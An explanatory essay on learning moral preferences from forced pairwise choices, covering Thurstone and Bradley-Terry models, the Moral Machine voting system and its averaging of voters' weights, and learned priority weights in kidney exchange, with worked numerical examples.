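# Learning Moral Preferences from Pairwise Comparisons, and the Assumption That People Can Always Choose

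## How choices between two options become a model of preferences

Learning moral preferences from pairwise comparisons turns people's judgements about particular cases into a rule that can decide new ones. Researchers show a person two outcomes, say a kidney going to one patient or to another, and ask which is better. After a few dozen questions, they fit a statistical model to the answers and use it to predict the person's choices between patients they weren't asked about. Computer scientists have tried the method on self-driving cars that cannot avoid hitting someone (the Moral Machine website), on the allocation of kidneys and donated food, and on the answers of language models. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) adds life jackets and medical resources to the list.

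The statistical methods are much older than these uses. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to place handwriting specimens, children's drawings or lifted weights on a scale using only judgements of "better" or "worse", "heavier" or "lighter". A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a similar method for chess, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered in 1952.

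### Why comparisons

Philosophers have debated moral principles for centuries, and nobody has a specification of them that a machine could follow. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the usual reason for not taking the simpler approach of asking people for their principles and programming those. People who would never agree on a theory of who deserves what may still be able to say which of two patients should get a kidney.

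Asking for a full ranking is no easier. *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* (Lu, 2015) argues that the effort of working out and reporting a complete ranking is one of the main reasons organisations do not use many well-studied voting methods. When options differ in something continuous, such as age, there are infinitely many of them, so nobody could rank them all. Ratings out of ten don't require a full ranking, but respondents may use the scale differently, so one person's seven may mean the same as another's five. Pairwise comparisons need no shared scale, because respondents only have to say which of two options they prefer.

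A drawback of pairwise comparisons is that a single answer of "A" doesn't show whether the person prefers A slightly or strongly. The models estimate the strength of preferences from how inconsistent people's answers are.

### Features and utility

First the options need a description. In a survey about kidneys, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, described each patient by three features: age, alcoholic drinks per week and number of young dependents. They then gave each patient a utility, a number that stands for how good the respondent finds it that this patient gets the kidney, and computed it as a weighted sum:

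u = w₁ × age + w₂ × drinks + w₃ × dependents

The fitting procedure estimates each respondent's weights. For most respondents, McElfresh and colleagues found negative weights on age and drinks and a positive weight on dependents.

In this invented example, a respondent with weights of −0.02 per year of age, −0.1 per weekly drink and +0.8 per dependent compares two patients. The brackets show what each feature contributes.

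| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 (−0.5) | 50 (−1.0) |
| Drinks per week | 1 (−0.1) | 8 (−0.8) |
| Young dependents | 2 (+1.6) | 3 (+2.4) |
| Utility | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A weighted sum is a crude model of moral thought because it counts the fifteenth drink exactly as much as the first, and adds the same amount for a dependent whether the patient is 25 or 70. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) lists this kind of misspecification among the main obstacles to modelling moral preferences. It cites Cohen and Ahn, who fitted linear and nonlinear models to people's answers in moral dilemmas and found that exponential ones often fitted best. Researchers keep the linear form largely because it has so few weights that a few dozen answers can give a rough estimate of them.

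### From utility to a probability

People do not always choose the option with the higher utility, so this respondent may not pick A every time. Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, reports that a substantial fraction of choices reverse when experimenters repeat the question minutes or days later. Thurstone had started from the same observation about lifted weights. He proposed that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the observer reports whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment.

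In modern terms this is a random utility model. On each occasion the respondent feels u(A) + e(A) for patient A and u(B) + e(B) for patient B, where the e's are random errors, and picks the larger. So the respondent chooses A when

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B), which is the same as e(B) − e(A) < u(A) − u(B).

The chance of choosing A is therefore the chance that the difference between two random errors is less than the utility gap, here 0.4. The remaining step is to choose a distribution for the errors.

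Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Noothigattu and colleagues use his model, known as the Thurstone-Mosteller model, with independent errors of variance ½ each. The variances add, so the difference between the errors has variance 1, and the chance of choosing A is Φ(u(A) − u(B)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If u(A) is 0.4 higher than u(B), the chance of choosing A is about 66%.

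The Bradley-Terry model comes out of the same set-up if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. Write π = e^u for an option's "strength". With Gumbel errors, the chance that the felt utility of B lies below some value x is exp(−π(B)e^(−x)). Multiply this by the probability density of A's felt utility at x, integrate over all x, and the result is short:

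P(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The two patients have strengths e^1.0 = 2.72 and e^0.6 = 1.82, so the probability of choosing A is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.82), or about 60%. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the utility gap.

There is a psychological argument for each error distribution. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it tends towards a normal distribution, and if it is the largest of them, it usually tends towards a Gumbel. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect these derivations and many more in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, but observe that the two fitted models are usually very similar. The 66% and the 60% above differ only because the two models measure utility in different units. A gap of 0.25 in the Thurstone-Mosteller model also gives 60%, and fitting either model to real answers would adjust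 its scale to match them.

### Fitting the model

The researcher has only people's answers, not their utilities. The utilities are estimated by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that would have made those answers most probable.

Suppose a respondent compares patients A and B ten times and picks A six times. The Bradley-Terry model converts any utility gap between A and B into a probability p of choosing A, and the probability of this particular run of answers is p⁶(1 − p)⁴. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so statisticians take the logarithm, 6 log p + 4 log(1 − p), which is called the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean better predictions. A gap of 0, which makes each choice a coin flip, scores −6.93. A gap of 2, which gives A an 88% chance of being chosen, scores −9.27 because it makes four choices of B unlikely.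 The best score, −6.73, comes at a gap of log(6/4), or about 0.4, where the model gives A a 60% chance of being chosen, matching the respondent's answers.

The best score is only slightly better than the score for coin-flipping, and it could not be much better when the answers are so nearly even. Researchers usually divide the score by the number of answers, which gives coin-flipping −0.69 for any forced comparison. Among the respondents of McElfresh and colleagues who had to choose a patient every time, the standard logistic model reached a median of −0.55 on answers not used to fit it. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 58% for the choices people made, compared with 50% for coin-flipping.

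Surveys seldom repeat one pair ten times. They show many different pairs, and the features tie these together. If a respondent chose option X over option Z, only the difference between their features matters, and Noothigattu and colleagues look for the list of weights β that maximises

Σ log Φ(β · (X − Z))

summed over all the respondent's answers, where the dot means "multiply each feature difference by its weight and add up". This function is concave. It has no false summits on which a computer could get stuck, so the search is fast enough to run separately for very large numbers of people.

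### What the numbers mean

Adding 100 to both utilities gives patient A 101.0 and patient B 100.6. The gap is still 0.4 and A still has a 60% chance of being chosen, so the two sets of utilities can't be distinguished by any number of comparisons. For this reason, Thurstone called the zero point of his scale arbitrary, and Noothigattu and colleagues leave a constant term out of their utility formula because it would not change the probabilities. In the strength form of the model, adding a constant to the utilities means multiplying every strength by the same factor. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) fixes this factor by requiring the strengths to sum to one, which is only a convention.

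The fitted utilities describe how the outcomes compare, not how good the respondent thinks each one is. The numbers could be the same whether the respondent thought both outcomes were excellent or both were dreadful. So a utility of 0.6 for patient B does not mean that the respondent approves of giving B the kidney, and a negative utility would not mean disapproval. Nor is A "1.67 times as valuable" as B, because adding a constant to both utilities changes that ratio. Noothigattu and colleagues warn against a related mistake. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient has nine times the value to society.

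Multiplying the utilities does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 2.0 and 1.2, for example, raises A's chance to 69%. The size of a gap between utilities is therefore always relative to the size of the error. If two respondents care about age, drink and dependents in the same proportions but one answers more erratically, that person gets smaller weights on all three, exactly as if they cared less. Someone who wavers because they find the questions agonising can end up with the same fitted weights as someone who finds them dull.

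### Completeness and transitivity

Economists usually require a person's preferences to meet two conditions before representing them with a utility function. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that meet both conditions form a ranking, possibly with ties, and numbers can represent it if preferred options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones.

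Representing preferences with single utilities also implies completeness, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A researcher who gives every patient a single utility has therefore assumed completeness before asking any questions.

Transitivity lets a model predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. For example, if a patient C has utility 0.1, the odds on B over C are 1.65 to 1. The odds on A over B are 1.49 to 1, so in the Bradley-Terry model the odds on A over C are the product of the two, 2.46 to 1, or a 71% chance. A respondent with these utilities who answers each of the three comparisons once will still produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) about 22% of the time. The model treats every such cycle as error, because the underlying utilities cannot form one.

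A failure of completeness has no comparable sign. A respondent who must pick A or B will pick one even if their preferences don't rank the two, so no single answer shows that the ranking is missing.

### Three ways to get an even split

If 100 people compare two patients and 50 choose each one, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives the patients equal utility. Very different groups could have produced that 50-50 split.

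Each respondent may find the patients about equally deserving and let some passing influence decide the answer. In that case, roughly half of them would switch if they were asked again tomorrow. Thurstone built his law for this kind of variation, which arises when one observer lifts the same two weights hundreds of times and judges which is heavier.

An even split can also mean that respondents disagree, with fifty who would always save the younger patient and fifty who would always save the one with more dependents. The field's notation doesn't distinguish this from one person's varying choices. Im (2024), in *Stochastic Choice Theory (Ch 1&2)*, points out that a choice frequency can mean either the fraction of times one person picked an option or the fraction of a population that picks it. Thurstone knew that going from one observer to a group took an extra assumption, which he thought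 safe unless prejudices for or against particular elements split the group. That assumption may be reasonable for handwriting, but such splits are to be expected on questions about who should live.

The respondents may also be unable to decide. Each sees strong reasons for both patients and has no settled way to weigh them, but the survey requires an answer. If they pick at random, repeating the question will not distinguish them from people who find the patients equal, because both groups will change their answers. If they fall back on a habit, such as always choosing the younger patient, their consistent answers will make them look firmly convinced.

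The hospital should act differently in each case. If everyone considers the patients equal, it can flip a coin. If the public is divided, it should hold a vote, or at least admit that half the people will not get the choice they want. If people cannot decide, it is far from obvious that they have given the hospital any instruction.

### The assumption

Most systems that learn moral preferences rely on forced choices, comparisons in which the respondent must pick one of two options. Some surveys add a third answer, such as flipping a coin, but the standard models cannot represent it.

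In the table of patients, age and drink favour patient A by 1.2 and dependents favour patient B by 0.8, but the model keeps only the net difference of 0.4. Two patients who are identical except that one is 20 years younger also differ by 0.4, so the model predicts the same 60% chance, even though there is one modest reason to choose one patient and none to choose the other. More generally, Flanigan and Si prove that models based on a single score difference, including Bradley-Terry, match the special case in which any indecision becomes noise between two decisive answers.

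The assumption is therefore that, for every pair of options a researcher might show, the respondent prefers one or finds them equally good, and that any wavering is random error around that judgement. The first part, completeness, is a claim about people's preferences, and the second is a claim about their behaviour. Both could be close enough to true when people compare lifted weights and still be false when they decide who should receive a kidney. Thurstone's 1927 law applies when the experimenter allows no "equal" judgements, and it counts every difference in impression, however slight, as a judgement for one option. Thurstone thought this was probably not quite correct for very small differences, but he considered the effect minor and ignored it.

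## Learning each voter's preferences and taking a vote: the Moral Machine system

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. It opened in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues wanted to find out what the public expects of such cars. Other researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models. Noothigattu and colleagues used the visitors' answers to build a system that learns each visitor's preferences and takes a vote when a car faces a new dilemma.

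### What visitors could answer

The data come from the site's Judge mode, which shows pictures of two outcomes of the same accident under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another, and the deaths are certain in both cases. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which includes a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a criminal, doctors, athletes, a dog and a cat.

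A session has thirteen dilemmas. Two dilemmas test each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, women against men, young against old, fit against less fit, and high against low social status. The remaining one is random. The site also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Visitors answer by clicking on one of the two outcomes. They cannot answer "I can't decide" or "both are equally bad", or leave the choice to chance. As Awad and colleagues explain, visitors can leave mid-session, but then someone who quit because a question was unbearable looks the same as someone who got bored.

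The site could also have detected hesitation by asking the same question again, but it draws its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice. Awad and colleagues observe that ethical codes for machines seldom recognise that people experience inner conflict, but their website had no way to record it.

### What they answered

Awad and colleagues measured each preference by how much more often visitors spared characters with a given feature than characters without it, averaging over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so when the two faced each other, visitors spared the young about three times in four. Visitors only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians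 over passengers, or staying on course over swerving.

Countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America and places with some French influence. Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey about themselves, differences in age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any preference. However, the visitors chose to come to the site, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

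Like any pooled result, the three-to-one split in favour of the young doesn't show whether visitors disagreed with one another or individually wavered. Bigman and Gray (2020) go further in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attributing the apparent preference for treating lives unequally to the forced choice.

### A model for each voter

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, whom they call voters. They described each outcome by 23 numbers: how many of each of the twenty character types it affects, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. They fitted a separate Thurstone-Mosteller model to each voter's answers, with one weight for each number.

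The average voter answered only about 14 comparisons, from which the procedure has to estimate 23 weights. Usually many different sets of weights will reproduce all of a voter's answers, and the likelihood can't determine which set is right. The likelihood may not even have a maximum, because if a set of weights reproduces every answer, doubling them all makes those answers more probable.

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons may be too few and mention two remedies. The first is to assume, as Kim and colleagues did, that all the voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers contribute to each person's estimates. This made their predictions of Moral Machine choices more accurate. The second is to ask more questions. In a related project on food donations, many voters answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted choices with roughly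 90% accuracy.

Some voters will have been careless or poorly informed, but Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when they combine the models. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but not for a prejudice that most voters share or a habit that many fall back on when they can't decide.

### One model for everybody

Noothigattu and colleagues combine the 1.3 million voter models in advance into a single Thurstone-Mosteller model of society, because a car could not evaluate them all in time during an emergency.

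Ideally the summary would give each possible ranking of the options the same share of support as it has among the voters' models. The Thurstone-Mosteller model has no simple formula for the probability of a ranking, however, so they match utilities instead. For any outcome x, they take the average of all the voters' random utilities and look for the weights β whose utility distribution comes closest to it. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The only part of it that depends on β is

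(β̄ · x − β · x)²

where β̄ is the average of the voters' weights. This is zero for every outcome when β = β̄, so the best summary is just the average of each weight.

Averaging voters' weights can favor a different outcome than taking a vote would. Suppose two voters put outcome A one unit of utility above outcome B, and a third puts B three units above A. The first two will each choose A 84% of the time, and the third will choose B 99.9% of the time. If each of them voted, A would get 56% of the vote on average. But the average utility gap is (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or about −0.33, so the summary model ranks B above A.

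The third voter's preference wins because their weights are larger. Erratic answers shrink a person's weights, so people who waver have less influence over the average, at least when there are enough answers per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues don't defend this as a principle of fair voting, and it isn't obvious why someone who finds a life-and-death question difficult should have less influence.

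Averaging can also hide disagreement among voters. If half the voters put A two units above B and the other half put B two units above A, the average gap is zero, even though the voters have firm views.

### Holding the vote

The system takes a vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not determine what to do. It treats the summary model's probabilities as shares of the voters. If the model gives the ranking "A, then B, then C" a probability of 20%, the system acts as if 20% of the voters held that ranking.

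The system then needs a voting rule. Plurality picks the option that the most voters rank first. Borda count gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it and adds up the points across voters. Copeland's method counts how many other options an option beats in head-to-head majority votes. These rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, and social choice theorists have long argued about which is best.

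Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the argument by using a relation they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B has at least as much support as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In their example with three options, the rankings with A above B have the following support.

| Ranking with A above B | Support | After exchanging A and B | Support |
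|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35% | B, A, C | 35% |
| A, C, B | 10% | B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 10% | C, B, A | 0% |

Each number on the left is at least as large as the number beside it, so A swap-dominates B. The same check shows that A and B both swap-dominate C.

With 100 such voters, A wins the Borda count with 135 points, against 125 for B and 40 for C. A also wins under Copeland's method, because it beats B by 55 votes to 45 and C by 80 to 20. Under plurality, A and B tie for the win with 45 first places each, so A is a winner under all three rules.

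### Why the voting rules agree

Theorem 4.1 of Noothigattu and colleagues applies to the Thurstone-Mosteller model and to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. In both models, the option with the highest mean utility in any finite set is among the winners under every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule treats all voters alike, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winning option up in people's rankings never makes it lose and never turns a losing option into a winner. Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's method meet all three conditions.

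The proof first shows that an option with a higher mean utility swap-dominates one with a lower mean utility. Suppose A's mean utility μ(A) is at least as high as B's, and consider two felt utilities, a high one h and a low one l. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the probability density for A feeling like h and B like l, divided by the density for the reverse, is

exp(2(h − l)(μ(A) − μ(B)))

This is never less than 1, because neither bracket is negative. So whatever values the other options have, the model makes A at least as likely to come out above B as the reverse, with their values swapped. Adding up all the cases that produce a given ranking shows that any ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with A and B swapped.

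The rest of the proof concerns the voting rule. Suppose A swap-dominates B, but the rule picks B and rejects A. Wherever a ranking with A above B has more supporters than the same ranking with A and B swapped, let the extra supporters switch to the swapped ranking. This raises B and lowers A, so by monotonicity B still wins and A still loses. But the new electorate is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a neutral rule must now pick A and reject B, which is a contradiction.

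So the rule cannot pick B without also picking A. The option with the highest mean utility swap-dominates all the others, so if the rule did not pick it, the rule could not pick any other option either. The system can therefore skip the vote, compute a weighted sum for each option and choose the option with the largest sum.

### Does the choice of voting rule matter?

Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that which voting rule to use and how to compute its result are both moot in their setting. They are correct, but only because the summary model has already removed the kinds of disagreement that make voting rules give different results.

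In an invented electorate, 45% of voters rank the options A, C, B, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 15% rank them C, B, A. Plurality picks A, which has the most first places, even though A loses to both rivals head to head. Borda count and Copeland's method pick C, the compromise, which beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 60 to 40.

No single Thurstone-Mosteller model could produce this electorate, because such a model requires that either A swap-dominates C or C swap-dominates A. The ranking A, C, B has 45% support and its swapped version C, A, B has none, so C does not swap-dominate A. The ranking C, B, A has 15% and its swapped version A, B, C has none, so A does not swap-dominate C. If Noothigattu and colleagues fitted models to these voters and averaged them, the averaged model would replace the three camps with an imaginary population whose members share one set of utilities and differ only by random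 error.

The averaging is therefore the system's real voting rule. Before the official vote begins, it determines how a strong minority preference counts against a weak majority one, and whether a compromise can win. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), who include two of the system's designers, agree in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the summary makes the voting rule a "nonissue", and add that it may significantly reduce accuracy.

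### How often the shortcut changes the result

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging on the Moral Machine data from all 1,303,778 voters. They generated 3,000 test dilemmas and, for each, compared the option that the summary model preferred with the Borda winner among the individual voters' models. They estimated the Borda winner by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing a ranking from that voter's model. The two options matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options, and this rate fell gradually to 95.1% as they increased the number of options to ten.

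Reversals like the one with the three voters above therefore seem to be rare in practice. But both winners come from the same fitted models, so the test shows only that averaging loses little compared with letting the models vote, not whether the models vote as the people would. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this on the real data, since nobody knows which options the 1.3 million people would choose together.

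They could test it on simulated voters, whose true weights they had set. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons per voter raised this to 92.4%. With twenty features and 30 comparisons per voter, accuracy was only 74.6%. The Moral Machine models have more than twenty features and about half as many comparisons per voter, but they also have far more voters. Going from 20 simulated voters to 40 raised accuracy with ten features from 84.3% to 89.3%. A large electorate may well make up for poor individual models, provided that real voters, like the simulated ones, are inconsistent only through random error.

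### Voting rules when the models make mistakes

If the system takes a vote among the individual models, the choice of voting rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues were working on food donations, where there are few voters and no emergencies, so their system could consult every voter's model each time. They asked which voting rules would produce the same result from imperfect predictions of the voters' rankings as from the true rankings.

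They assumed that each voter has a true ranking and that the predicted ranking follows a Mallows model centered on it. In this model, the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ lies between 0 and 1. The predictions are almost always right when φ is near 0 and almost random when it is near 1. The assumption suits models learned from pairwise comparisons because researchers measure the accuracy of such models by the share of pairs the models get right.

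Kahng and colleagues proved that Borda count is robust to these errors. If one option leads another by a sufficient margin in average Borda score, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that this property fails for a large family of rules, including Copeland's method, that rank the options by pairwise majority whenever those majorities form a ranking without cycles.

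In an example based on their proof, prediction errors reverse the result of a vote. Suppose 100 voters rank ten options, and 55 put X first and Y second, while 45 put Y first and X last. With φ = 0.5, a prediction reverses a voter's top two options a third of the time, but it reverses the first and the last less than 1% of the time. About 18 of X's 55 supporters will therefore appear to prefer Y, and almost none of Y's 45 supporters will appear to prefer X. A true majority of 55 to 45 for X becomes a predicted majority of about 63 to 37 for Y. Adding voters makes the wrong majority more certain.

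Borda count puts Y ahead of X by 845 points to 495 in the true rankings and keeps Y ahead in the predicted ones, so it is robust in the sense that the prediction errors don't change its answer. But 55 of the 100 voters prefer X to Y, so anyone who believes the majority should win needs better predictions rather than Borda count.

The proof also relies on an electorate constructed to produce the weakness that Kahng and colleagues found. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) reports simulated elections with ten candidates and 100 voters, whose rankings varied around a shared central ranking. Of the five rules it compared, Copeland's method and Borda count were the most robust, and plurality was the least. The weakness probably matters most when voters are divided, as they often are on moral questions.

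### Averaging and minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how averaging voters' weights affects people in the minority. They modeled a population with a majority and a minority, where everyone in a group has the same weights. They calculated how often the averaged weights produce the minority's choice in cases where the groups disagree.

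Each group's weights can be pictured as an arrow. Only the arrow's direction affects which option scores higher, and the averaged arrow points somewhere between the two groups' arrows. If the test cases are spread evenly over all directions, the fraction of disputes that the minority wins equals the angle between the majority's arrow and the averaged arrow, divided by the angle between the majority's arrow and the minority's.

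If a 30% minority's arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average arrow turns about 23 of the 90 degrees toward the minority's, so the minority wins 26% of disputes. It wins about 13% if the arrows are 150 degrees apart, and none if they point in opposite directions. The more the minority disagrees with the majority, the further its influence falls below its share of the population.

This is a defect if influence should be proportional, but ordinary majority voting does worse by the same standard. In a population of two uniform groups, a majority vote on each dilemma would give the minority no influence. Feffer and colleagues also give every arrow the same length, whereas in the Moral Machine system the length varies with how consistently people answer. A minority that answers very consistently could therefore have more influence than these figures suggest, and one that answers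 less consistently could have less.

Their other objection is that averaging rewards exaggeration. Members of the minority can pull the average towards them by reporting more extreme weights than they hold. The majority can do the same, and because it is larger, it can always find a report that brings the average back to its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group would want to change its report. If the groups are similar in size and almost directly opposed, there is no stable outcome.

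The proof assumes that people report their weights directly and know the size of each group and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine instead clicked on pictures, and they had little reason to exaggerate because their answers would not control any cars. A system that controlled real cars would give people a reason to exaggerate.

As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues consider taking the median of each weight instead of the mean. An individual then gains nothing by exaggerating, but the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. They also consider random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, and a minority of 30% gets its way 30% of the time on average. They repeat the usual complaint that it leaves too much to chance. A single draw for all cars would impose one person's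 morality on everyone, while a new draw for each accident could make two identical accidents end differently. Feffer and colleagues don't settle on any of these rules, and they suggest that people may also need ways to debate their differences before anyone combines their answers.

### Does popular opinion settle what is right?

Even if the models were perfect and nobody exaggerated, most people could still be wrong. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted in Big Think, remarked that the method makes a machine ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are. Nagler and Helbing (2018) object that a poll should not decide whether to put children before the elderly or women before men, because many constitutions rest on the principle that people have equal standing. Etienne, in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that adding up uninformed beliefs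 does not produce reasoned knowledge, and that people reach ethical decisions by reasoning and debate, not by voting. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to the question itself, because it asks what one driver ought to do and the answer then becomes a rule for every car.

Awad and colleagues write that the public's preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but that people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. They give the example of Germany, whose ethics commission on automated driving prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age. This rule conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young. They leave the decision to policymakers, but warn them to expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*,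 members of the Moral Machine team likewise say that crowdsourcing has a "modest yet valuable" role in informing policymakers.

This is a good defence of the survey, but it doesn't fully cover the voting system, which makes the decision itself instead of advising a person who makes it. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that ethicists have not agreed on principles, so society's view is the best approximation available. They add that designers can introduce legal and ethical principles over time and leave the vote for cases that these don't settle. One of them, Ariel Procaccia, told The Outline that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment.

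Somebody must choose the rules for these cars, and the public has a stronger claim to do so than the manufacturers. This is a better argument for a vote than disagreement among philosophers, which doesn't show that the average visitor to a website is more likely to be right. The public's claim is still compatible with limits on what people may vote about. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should help decide who lives. If designers applied the German rule to their model, little would remain of its 23 features except the numbers of humans and animals, whether they are in the car or on the road, and whether they are crossing legally.

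## Setting priorities for kidneys, hearts and food donations

Unlike a car maker, which can hope that the Moral Machine's dilemmas never arise, transplant programmes and food charities regularly choose between recipients, so somebody has to set their priorities. Several research groups have tried to learn those priorities from comparisons, as weights either for each kind of patient or for each result of an allocation policy.

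### Weights for kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, such patient-donor pairs trade donors in cycles, with each pair's donor giving a kidney to the next pair's patient. Exchanges usually limit cycles to between two and four pairs because all the operations must happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Finding the best set of cycles is computationally hard, and exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to do it. These algorithms give some patients more weight than others, and the committees that set the weights often do so in an opaque and ad hoc way.

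Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn the weights from ordinary people. They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which characteristics should and should not count. Eighty said age should count and ten said it should not, though the instructions had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came second (53 to 5) and general health third (44 to 9). Having dependents came a distant fourth, and the researchers left it out.

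They gave each of the top three characteristics two values, which makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 respondents saw all 28 pairs and picked the patient who should receive a single available kidney. Freedman and colleagues describe no "equal" or "cannot decide" answer, and their 8,092 recorded choices are exactly 28 per respondent. (Some later kidney surveys let people flip a coin.)

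The middle column below shows the scores from a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the answers. "Cancer" means skin cancer in remission, and "healthy" means no other major health problems. The right-hand column shows a second set of weights in the same order, but with tiny, equal gaps between them. The researchers used these to test whether the sizes of the scores matter.

| Patient | Bradley-Terry score | Evenly spaced weight |
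|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

### Breaking a tie

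The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the patients' profiles. It then searches the matchings with that many transplants for the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Suppose pair 1 has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while pairs 2 and 3 each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. Pair 1 can trade with either of the others but not both, so two patients get kidneys either way. The patients in pairs 2 and 3 both rarely drink, but pair 2's is 30 and has had skin cancer, for a score of 0.236, while pair 3's is 70 and otherwise healthy, for a score of 0.070. Pair 1's patient adds the same amount to the total in either trade, so the algorithm matches pair 1 with pair 2.

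If a three-way exchange were possible without pair 2, the algorithm would have to choose it, no matter how low its patients scored. Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores override the number of transplants, because nobody in their survey had compared two patients with three.

In 20 simulations of a kidney exchange, each covering five years of daily matching, the algorithm matched about 61.7% of the pairs overall, with or without the scores. Every type of patient had about the same chance of being matched without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, it matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type.

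Almost all of the change was among pairs with a patient of blood type O or a donor of type AB, which are the hardest to match. Other pairs did about as well under either algorithm. A rule that only breaks ties can therefore make a large difference to patients who already have trouble finding a donor.

### Is the top patient worth four of the next?

Noothigattu and colleagues had the kidney algorithm in mind when they warned that a 90% chance of being preferred over another patient does not make a patient nine times as valuable. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 90% chance means the two patients' scores are in the ratio 9 to 1, and the algorithm adds up scores as if they measured benefit.

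But the scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another. Suppose every respondent thinks that a past skin cancer barely matters, but uses it to decide between two patients who are otherwise identical. If the survey asked only about those two, everyone would choose the one who never had skin cancer, because nothing favors the other. The fitted ratio between their scores would then have no upper limit, which would make a trivial reason look overwhelming.

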